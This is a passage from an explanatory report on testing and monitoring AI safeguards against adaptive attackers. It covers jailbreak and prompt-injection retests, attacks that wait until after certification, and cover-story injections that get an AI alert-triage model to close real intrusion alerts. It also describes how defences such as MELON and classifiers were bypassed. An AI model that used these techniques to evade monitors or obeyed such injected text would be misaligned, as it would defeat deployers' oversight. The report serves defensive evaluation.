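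Planning for the worst case gives the wrong answer here because it guards against a response that the fraudster has no reason to choose. It favours the narrow filter, whose worst outcome is −8, over the broad one, whose worst outcome is −9.

The broad filter works only while the company keeps it. Once the fraudster has left, the company could gain 3 points by going back to the narrow filter, but he would then return. The choice of filter also depends on a guess about the fraudster's payoffs. If disguise under the broad filter were worth 2 to him, he would stay, the company would lose 9, and the narrow filter would be better.

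Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, built spam filters on this principle. For each possible filter, their method predicts how a spammer would rewrite his messages, given that rewriting takes effort. It then picks the filter that does best on the rewritten messages. This spammer sees the new filter before he writes, whereas the spammer in the 2004 experiment by Dalvi and colleagues planned as though the filter had not changed.

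They trained each filter on 400 old messages and tested it on later mail from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than an ordinary statistical filter in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. It also beat a version that assumed the spammer wanted to do as much damage as possible, by 48 to 9, but had only a small advantage, 16 to 14, over an earlier model in which both sides move at the same time. The game models gained little on a collection that covered only three months, probably because the spam had barely changed.

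These tests used recorded spam, which is hard to avoid, but its senders were reacting to the filters in general use at the time and had never encountered the ones being tested. The results show that the game models perform better as spam changes over several years, but not how a spammer would respond to one of these filters.

Brückner and Scheffer assume that the spammer acts rationally and knows the filter completely. Most attackers know less, because they have to learn about a safeguard by probing it, so assuming complete knowledge is usually pessimistic. Assuming rationality could be too optimistic for an activist who ignores costs. A planner who faces several kinds of opponent can write a payoff table for each and check whether the same filter is best in all of them.

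### An attacker who waits

An attacker can also respond to the test itself by doing nothing until a system has passed its safety assessment, much as some car makers fitted software that cut emissions only under test conditions. In the preprint *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) works out how much harm an attacker can do this way.

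In Singh's setting, an assessor watches a system do a series of tasks and counts bad events, such as a banking assistant breaking a security rule. Once the rate looks low enough, the assessor certifies the system. An outside attacker can interfere with what the system reads, for example by altering the replies from one of its software tools. The attacker waits until the system is certified, then interferes with every task. While he waits, the assessor's record is the same as it would be without him, so no statistical method can detect him.

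If certification permits H further tasks without inspection, the expected number of extra bad events is at least

H × (v − c) × (1 − γ)

Here v is the rate of bad events under attack, c is the rate without an attack, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that the assessor certifies a system nobody is attacking. Suppose a certificate covers 1,000 tasks, the attack works half the time, bad events never happen without an attack, and good systems pass 95% of the time. The attacker can then cause at least 475 bad events.

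The formula does not include the length of the test. Singh calculates that ruling out a rate just one percentage point above a reference level of 45% would take about 23,000 trials, compared with 40 in his experiment. Those trials would support a stronger claim about behaviour during the test, but the attacker's number of events would still be 475. An assessor could reduce that number to zero by never certifying anything, so the formula includes the chance that a good system passes.

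The result depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker can leave everything the assessor sees exactly as it would be without him.
- He learns of the certificate before his next move and keeps his access afterwards.
- The assessor cannot withdraw the certificate and stops inspecting once it is issued.
- The attack raises the rate of bad events.

If any of these fails, the attacker loses his guarantee. For example, if the deployer cut off outside control over the tool replies after certification, the attacker would have nothing to switch on.

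Singh tested the idea on simulated systems. In one experiment he took 48 banking assistants that had passed and ran each through four more tasks, once with the attack and once without. There were 96 violations in the 192 runs with the attack and none in the 191 control runs that gave a usable result.

Another experiment dropped the assumption that the attacker sees the certificate. An AI model played the attacker and received only a signal that was right 80% of the time. On average, it estimated a 7% chance that certification had already happened during the assessment and a 74% chance afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 for an attacker whose signal was random. That difference is less certain, because it could be due to chance if the missing results went against the hypothesis.

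Continued observation restores part of the protection. Singh's monitor keeps a running score of how much better the record fits a raised rate of bad events than the reference rate, and it permanently stops the system when the score gets too high. It tests many possible raised rates at once, so an attacker cannot escape detection by choosing a moderate one. The number of bad events beyond those expected at the reference rate can grow only roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. With a 5% limit on false alarms and the 16.8% reference rate that Singh used for the banking tasks, his formula allows at most about 76 extra events in 1,000 tasks and 260 in 10,000.

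If the true rate without an attack is zero, an attacker can cause up to 168 events in 1,000 tasks without exceeding the monitor's 16.8% reference rate. Singh set the rate that high because he had only 20 clean runs, and although none had a violation, so few runs cannot rule out a fairly high rate. Longer testing does help here, because it justifies a lower reference rate.

In a live trial with 24 tasks per run, monitoring cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 on average, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 runs without an attack. Part of the reduction came from the monitored systems doing less work, since they completed about 12 of the 24 tasks on average. A deployer would have to weigh the lost work against the drop in violations.

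The monitor cannot undo harm that occurs before the alarm, so it suits small, repeated losses better than a single catastrophic one. It also needs a trustworthy record of every bad event. A banking assistant's transfers leave such a record, but a user who collects dangerous information through harmless-looking questions may leave no events for the monitor to count.

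## Testing against opponents who adapt

The estimates in the previous section start from a measured success rate, which depends on who is attacking. The easiest way to test a safeguard is to run a list of known jailbreaks against it and count how many still work. But the developer has usually seen those jailbreaks and may have trained the safeguard on them. An adaptive attacker finds out what the safeguard stops and keeps changing the attack until something gets through. A test without such an attacker can make a weak safeguard look nearly perfect.

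### Running the test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, outlines five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Developers state what their safeguards have to achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are good enough, plan how to reassess them after release, and then justify their conclusion. Much of the evidence comes from adaptive testing.

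To test against the data-theft gang from the earlier threat profile, the developer first has to define the harm. The gang's bottleneck was finding and copying customer records in an unfamiliar system, so testers could build a dummy company network and count a success only when the model helps them get the records out. Counting any answer that explained network scanning would give a higher success rate that had little to do with the gang.

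The developer then sets the attacker's access, number of tries and budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect the model's parameters, those who see its outputs with their probabilities, and those who see only the finished answer. The gang would see only answers, and might have a month, $5,000 and 20 accounts, some of them stolen. Nasr and colleagues want human testers to be given the details of every defence in the system. That seems right even if real attackers would start without those details, because they have much longer than the testers to work them out.

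Testers must be able to learn from failed attacks during the test. They write several versions of an attack, score the model's responses and revise the most promising versions, either by hand or with another AI model. Sending a fixed list of prompts in a fixed order is not adaptive testing, however clever the prompts are.

The results should include cost and time. One safeguard might be broken in ten minutes and another only after 90 hours of skilled work, and a success rate alone would not show the difference. A fuller report also gives the share of tasks that succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 tries, the hours and dollars spent before the first success, and the number of accounts the testers would have lost. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as a way to turn such results into decisions.

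Developers should repeat the test whenever they change the model, a classifier or the tools the model can use. Fixing one part of the system can leave another part vulnerable, and a new tool can give an attacker something worth attacking.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tests in those papers had generally used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

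The team mainly used three kinds of attack. In the first, an AI model wrote an attack, received the defended system's response and a score, and revised the attack up to five times. The team trained the model on the results of many such sessions, so it got better at beating that particular defence. In the second, a program kept a pool of the best attempts so far and had an AI model rewrite them. The third was a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack AI agents protected by the defences.

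| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that point the model back to its task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| A safety prompt tuned against known attacks | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Further training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
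| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker does not know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the check |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark, and the two defences in the first row had let through as few as 1%.

The filters failed because many successful injections looked like routine office notes, such as a supposed company policy that required the assistant to delete a file before it could change a meeting. Better engineering may not fix this, since a filter that blocked all such notes would also block real ones. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. Attackers who knew this got past it by writing instructions that applied only in the first run.

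The human contestants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that both they and the search program attempted, the contestants succeeded 100% of the time and the program 69%. This compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it does not show that a typical attacker would beat the program. But it suggests that developers who test only with automated attacks will miss some weaknesses.

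Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much that would cost, so their results do not show how much protection the defences give against a gang with $5,000. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of the twelve. They think filters are worth having against careless attackers, although combining several did not stop their own attacks.

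### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published longer trials of a defence that it uses in its own products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To train them, Anthropic writes rules about what content to allow and has a model generate many examples that follow or break the rules.

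In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 model-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

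So the version that people had failed to break was too strict to sell, and the version Anthropic could sell had faced mostly automated tests. In February 2025 Anthropic put the newer version online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By its count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. That is roughly one full success per 900 hours, which would be slow for most criminals, but nobody could tell from the 4.4% figure that someone would find a universal jailbreak within a week.

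Attackers had evaded the earlier output classifier, which could not see the request, by getting the model to disguise its answers as harmless. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), closes this gap with a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation. The system also uses signals from inside the model, and it sends only suspicious conversations to its most compute-intensive classifier. Anthropic reports that in 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's, and that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

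These are the company's accounts of its own safeguards, and outsiders have had more success against them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, says in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with its classifiers. FAR.AI worked with both companies to reduce the risks.

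UK AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They eventually found one in every system tested, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a member of its safeguards team. For some models, however, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies attributes to investment in safeguards. Scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the differences in resistance between models.

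Seven hours is still less than one working day for two people. UK AISI's testers are much better at this than most criminals, so the figure probably understates how long an ordinary gang would need. But once one skilled person posts a universal jailbreak, others can copy it.

### Public challenges

Anthropic's week online was one of several time-limited challenges. Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, runs many of the others. Between March 8 and April 6, 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in one of its contests, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. More than 62,000 succeeded, in some cases by getting an agent to reveal private records or make illegal payments.

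About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in Gray Swan's test, and every agent failed at least once. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* therefore reports a success rate of 100%, as well as one violation in every 25 chats. A seller could truthfully quote the 3.4% and a critic the 100%. A buyer should ask how many tries an attacker would get against her own system, which none of the three figures takes into account. Zou also found that 15% to 50% of attacks worked on other models.

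A later Gray Swan contest set attackers the harder goal of hijacking an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which worked on that contest, calls such competitions a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure, according to NIST. They draw on far more people than a company could hire. The average success rate is hard to interpret because it includes beginners' bad guesses and may count one person's successful trick many times. A prize also may not attract people who could earn more by keeping a jailbreak secret.

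A challenge in which nobody succeeds is also weak evidence. Willison (2026) describes an email assistant, built on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it leak a secret. If the attempts were independent and equally good, this rules out a success rate above about 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence. But a public mailbox can receive far more than 2,000 malicious messages. Willison thinks developers have made prompt injection much harder, but he still would not use such an assistant where one success could cause irreversible damage.

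### Two rankings from 2026

Companies' own tests are hard to compare because each company chooses its own attacks. FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team started with 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because developers block exact copies of popular jailbreaks. A program then combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

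The team first tried the attacks on small sets of harmful requests, then ran those that passed on the full set, which had 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. The dollar figures for the two models that withstood the attacks come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary.

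| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They are also based on random guessing, but about three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks. Someone with similar experience would therefore probably need only one or two tries.

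Timm and colleagues tested both Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, and the comparison shows why developers need to retest each version. Expert attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, a gap that seems too large to be an accident of the method. But Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four areas.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mean less than they appear to, because none of the 1,500 attacks changed in response to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live model because running them on thousands of combinations would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work where fixed attacks no longer do. In one such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (Davies and others, 2026), the attacking program gets only a flagged-or-not result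 from the classifier for each attempt and adjusts the attack a little at a time. The method produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but it also set off many flags, which a company watching its accounts might notice.

Fixed lists also miss attacks that depend on how people use a product. FAR.AI sent each attack in a single chat, sometimes with prepared follow-up messages, and gave the models no tools. A test like this would not have caught the weapons group in Yemen, which spread its work over many sessions. FAR.AI calls its ranking a floor and, based on other recent tests by its own team and outside groups, says that the strongest safeguards are still imperfect. The test can therefore identify models with serious problems, but it can't show that a model would resist attacks that aren't on the list.

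Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, covers agents and has 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on that benchmark. Attackers compromised Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures are more useful than most because they include the number of attacks, but they do not show what would happen after 1,000. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

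Google did badly in one ranking and came first in the other. The rankings covered different models, released months apart, and FAR.AI tested jailbreaks, whereas Gray Swan's figures are for prompt injection. A deployer choosing a model should look at results for the attack that threatens its own product.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps control of its findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership does not seem to have helped it much in that category.

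### An AI model that reads security alerts

Deployers need adaptive tests even for systems that attackers never log into. Large companies get more security alerts than their analysts can read, and some now use an AI model to close false alarms. The model's evidence includes text that an intruder can write, such as the name of a program's folder or the reason given for an access request. If the intruder's text leads the model to close the alert, it disappears from the analysts' list.

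Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Even without an adaptive attacker, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms from the analysts' list but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that the company's detection software had found.

Canale first planted fixed instructions in the text, such as a request to treat the event as harmless. These led the weaker of two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, to close one extra case and had no effect on Gemini 4. Then he had an AI model play the intruder. It could see only whether the alert had been closed, and could rewrite its text and try again.

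| Model reading the alerts | Attacks it dismissed without any planted text | Share of the rest dismissed after one try | After all tries | After all tries, with a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite (up to 8 tries) | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 (up to 4 tries) | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% | 8% |

When the intruder had eight tries, the weaker model missed about 34 of 46 attacks, some because of the intruder's text and others through its own mistakes. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the engineering team had authorised a program for an urgent repair. The model had instructions to treat every field as data rather than commands, but this did not help because the cover stories contained false information, not commands.

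The fixed policy in the last column let the model close an alert only if it stated at least 90% confidence and the detection software had not rated the alert as very risky. This roughly halved the intruder's success. Canale then built a complete system in which the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts. Of the 127 attacks that this system detected, 102 reached an analyst whatever the model decided. The adaptive intruder tried to hide seven of the remaining 25, with four rounds of feedback, and hid none. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had set off another alert that the intruder could not influence.

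This is one researcher's simulation, and real company logs are messier. On three new simulated companies, Gemini 4 hid four attacks without any help from an intruder. Still, deployers can limit which alerts the model may close and use an adaptive test to check whether that limit is strict enough.

### How tests mislead

Several of these studies also found errors in the testing itself. Most such errors leave signs that readers or testers can look for.

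- **Old attacks.** Attacks from a published list almost never work, while attacks that a tester wrote this week do.
- **Too few tries.** Success is still climbing when the budget runs out, as it was for Canale's weaker model after one try.
- **A blind grader.** FAR.AI used AI models to judge answers. They agreed with people on 89% of 600 answers but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that truly worked on 80% of requests would score a little over 60% and fall short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Having people grade a sample again reveals this, and it suggests that FAR.AI's counts are too low.
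- **A grader that the attacker can fool.** In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program learned that it could score well by repeating the target phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Someone has to read the highest-scoring attacks.
- **Wrong answers that count as harm.** Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Some of their jailbreaks may therefore be less useful than they look, although the researchers cite evidence that jailbroken models lose less of their ability as models improve. Only an expert in the subject can tell.
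- **Attack types that the builders had in mind.** Canale's complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types he had used to tune its rules, and 17% of the types he had held back. Developers can measure this gap only if they keep some attacks away from the people who build the defence.
- **Refusing nearly everything.** A safeguard can pass a test of harmful requests by blocking harmless ones as well, as Anthropic's first prototype did. The false positive rate on ordinary traffic shows this, so a success rate without one is incomplete.
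- **A small clean sample.** Canale's intruder failed in all seven cases, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. A confidence interval shows this.

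## Monitoring for resistance after release

Attackers can keep trying after testing ends, for as long as a system is in use, so developers and deployers continue to look for misuse after release. They check conversations as they happen, review stored ones later, compare accounts and collect reports from outside the company.

### What each layer can catch

A live check must decide within seconds, usually from a single conversation. This is a serious limit in cybersecurity. Anthropic wants Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests outright, such as help with ransomware, and to allow ordinary defensive work, such as fixing a known flaw. Requests for help breaking into a network fall between these, because hired security testers make them every day and criminals make them too. The difference is who is asking and whether the network's owner agreed, and a conversation is poor evidence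 of either. Anthropic intends to block these requests until it can better identify legitimate users.

Because of the safety margin mentioned earlier, Anthropic also blocks a large share of requests that probably come from defenders, such as requests for help scanning publicly accessible systems. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so Anthropic blocks more attacks but also refuses more honest users. Anthropic can adjust the margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

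When reviewing stored conversations later, the developer has time to use a slower and more capable model, ask a person to look, or search again after learning something new. If a jailbreak appears on a forum, the developer can search the past month's conversations for people who were already using it. This review comes too late to stop an answer, but the developer can still ban a user or warn a victim.

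Comparing conversations and accounts can reveal misuse that is not visible in any single conversation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together point to an attempted cyberattack. The weapons group in Yemen and the procurement manager in Moscow both relied on requests like these. Investigators can look for near-identical prompts, shared payment cards and network addresses, and customers who work through the chain of tasks in a threat profile.

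Outside reports cover what happens beyond the service. Victims discover frauds, journalists trace fake news sites, and researchers find jailbreaks before criminals use them. Some of this information never reaches the developer. 0DIN, a bounty programme that collects jailbreaks for many models, claims it already had 11 that worked on Fable 5 when one made headlines. 0DIN benefits from making the problem look large, but its claim is plausible given how many jailbreaks circulate.

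Outside signals are also the main way to notice protest. The #Keep4o posts began within hours of GPT-4o's removal, and a misuse classifier would not have flagged any of them, because complaining about a product is not misuse.

### What developers and deployers each know

Suppose an airline runs its customer-service chat on another company's model, and a fraudster tries to talk the chatbot into refunds. The airline knows whether he has a booking, how many refunds he has claimed and whether the money went out, but it would probably dismiss his first attempt as an oddity. The developer sees only the text arriving under the airline's account, so it could not tell a false claim from a true one, though it may notice the same wording at fifty other companies.

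The deployer's view of the system matters more when the model can act. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes a coding assistant that downloads a software project and reads its introductory file, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to fetch and run a malicious program. The deployer controls the assistant's tools, its permissions and the documents it reads, so the deployer can log which file the assistant opened and which command it then ran. The developer may see some of the text, but not what the program did afterwards. Dehghantanha proposes measures that deployers can calculate from such logs, including the rate of unsafe actions and the time taken to contain an attack. Logging also needs protection, since an insider could switch it off.

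Developers and deployers would each gain from the other's information, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that the arrangements for sharing it are immature. Developers often do not know how people use their models unless a deployer tells them. Deployers may hold logs containing personal data that they cannot legally share without consent, and they may have promised their customers confidentiality. Removing names does not always solve this, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them.

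The developer of an AI model and the organization using it each see only part of how it is used. An employer cannot see an employee paste company documents into a personal chatbot account, and the developer has no reason to find the account unusual. With an open-weight model, only the person running a copy has the records, and a criminal will not share them.

### What NIST found

Rao and colleagues wrote their study for NIST, which published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, according to what an organisation wants to know:

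- whether the system still works as intended;
- whether the service is reliable;
- whether people can understand the system and get good results from it;
- whether it withstands attacks and misuse;
- whether it complies with laws and rules;
- whether its wider effects are good for people.

Most resistance falls under attacks and misuse, but the only difficulty Rao and colleagues list specifically under that heading is detecting deception by the AI system itself. Their findings about human opponents are mostly under other headings. Under compliance, for example, they report that organisations do little to track violations of their terms of service. One workshop participant said many do not check whether people have adapted their models to produce child sexual abuse material. According to the literature they reviewed, developers also disclose little about how they respond to violations, or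 whether they give users a reason or let them appeal.

Several problems affect every kind of monitoring. Organisations lack agreed standards for what to measure, and participants said it was often unclear what to do after noticing something unusual. Human reviewers struggle to keep up when a system gains users quickly, and skilled staff are hard to hire. Some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the cost. Participants also complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that public tracking depends heavily on news coverage.

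Participants mentioned two problems with measurement. One is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have to meet a target for it. For instance, a team with a target for banned accounts might pursue the easy cases. The other is the streetlight effect, which is looking only where data is easy to get. Both would lead companies to concentrate on careless attackers.

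These findings show what practitioners worry about, but not how common each problem is. The participants were anonymous, the quotations come from notes, and the literature review stopped in June 2025, a year before the dispute over data retention described below. Rao and colleagues also leave basic questions open, including who should monitor, who should fix the problems found, and how often to check. A deployer can use their list to spot gaps in its plan, but the list does not provide a method.

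### Why most alarms are false

Malicious conversations are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Ten million conversations then include 100 malicious ones, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

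In general, if π is the share of conversations that are malicious, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

A higher catch rate hardly changes the result here, since a perfect one would add only one true alarm. The false positive rate matters much more, and it would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001% for half the alarms to be real. Anthropic reported that its newer classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would mean about 5,000 harmless conversations in ten million.

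If each alarm took a person five minutes to check, a service with ten million conversations a day would need about 840 hours of review daily, or more than 100 full-time reviewers. A developer can shorten the queue by passing flagged conversations to a second, slower detector. If that detector keeps 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, 94 real and 100 false alarms remain, which would take a person about 16 hours to check.

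The 1% is optimistic if both detectors make the same mistakes. The first detector's false alarms are the harmless conversations that look most like misuse, such as a novelist's questions about poison. If the second detector also flagged 30% of them, 3,000 false alarms would remain. The second detector therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or what the user did next.

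Account records provide such evidence. Suppose the ten million conversations come from 100,000 accounts with 100 each, and the malicious ones come from ten accounts with ten each. If false flags occur at random, about 9,500 harmless accounts would get at least one, but only about 15 would get three or more. All ten malicious accounts would almost certainly get at least three flags.

| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
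|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 conversations | about 10,000 conversations | 1% |
| A second detector checks the flags | 94 conversations | 100 conversations | 48% |
| Three flags on the same account | 10 accounts | 15 accounts | 40% |

However, false flags tend to fall repeatedly on the same customers, such as a security teacher who may set off the detector every week. If 100 such customers each triggered it in one conversation in ten, nearly all of them would reach three flags, and only about one flagged account in twelve would be malicious. Verifying what these customers do for a living would remove many of the false alarms but would reduce their privacy somewhat.

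An attacker can also avoid the threshold by opening a new account for every conversation, because no account would then reach three flags unless the developer linked the accounts. The developer has to keep testing the detector, because attackers who learn what it detects will lower the 99% rate.

The response should depend on the strength of the evidence. A single flag might justify sending a request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, because a mistake only means the user gets a poorer answer. A ban requires much stronger evidence, since most accounts with a single flag belong to innocent people.

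### When the developer keeps no data

Account-level checks require stored conversations, and some customers pay for a service that doesn't store them. Hospitals and banks, for example, may not want another company to hold their records. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the developer does not keep a business customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI leaves these customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. The developer can still run live checks, but it cannot go back later and compare conversations.

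Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models, such as Fable 5, for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Automated systems review the stored data, and Anthropic then deletes it, except for anything that a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep. Customers can still have zero retention only with older models.

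Anthropic expected its data-retention policy to be unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company as saying the decision posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the policy an unforced error.

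On August 19, OpenAI announced a system meant to offer both privacy and monitoring. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across a customer's related conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversations, for example to appeal. The one exception, which also applies under ordinary zero-retention contracts, is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

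By the time it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic had announced a similar system, which stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The rollout was due to begin in autumn 2026. Until then, Anthropic is letting eligible businesses use Fable models without data retention for their internal applications, though its live classifiers still apply.

These systems protect customers from curious or careless staff, but some software still has to read the conversations to judge them. They also make false alarms harder to sort out. A reviewer who knows only that an alert is "severe" and concerns hacking cannot open the conversation to check whether it was a training exercise, so the developer has to trust the software or ask the customer. Asking should work when a criminal has stolen an honest company's key, since the company will want to know, but it works badly when the customer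 is the attacker. OpenAI also did not explain in its announcement whether the software can connect attempts made through different customers, a method some of the distillation networks used.

Another approach is to study usage in aggregate. Anthropic's tool Clio gives analysts a picture of how people use its models without showing them individual conversations. An analyst could learn that requests about disguising malware had doubled in a month without seeing who made them. According to the tool's builders, cited by Rao and colleagues, Clio cannot determine what users intend, its patterns may not hold for other companies' models, and more detail means less privacy. A hundred malicious conversations could go unnoticed among thousands of similar harmless ones. Aggregate study is therefore better for noticing new kinds of misuse than for finding the people responsible.

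### Which companies accept jailbreak reports

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may not have anywhere to report it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both look for jailbreaks professionally, compared the options in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave heads FAR.AI. The table shows what they found.

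| Company | Where a jailbreak report can go | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Only accepted applicants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for the same weapons | Only accepted applicants, who sign an NDA |
| Anthropic | Programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, without an NDA or payment; researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers |
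| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No promise of action; jailbreaks fall outside the vulnerability programme |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Jailbreaks fall outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | No dedicated route named | Jailbreaks fall outside the vulnerability programme |

Exclusions from a reporting programme are not always obvious to the person making a report. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme covers only three. It sends people elsewhere to report the fourth, which is getting a model to produce forbidden content. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports at all.

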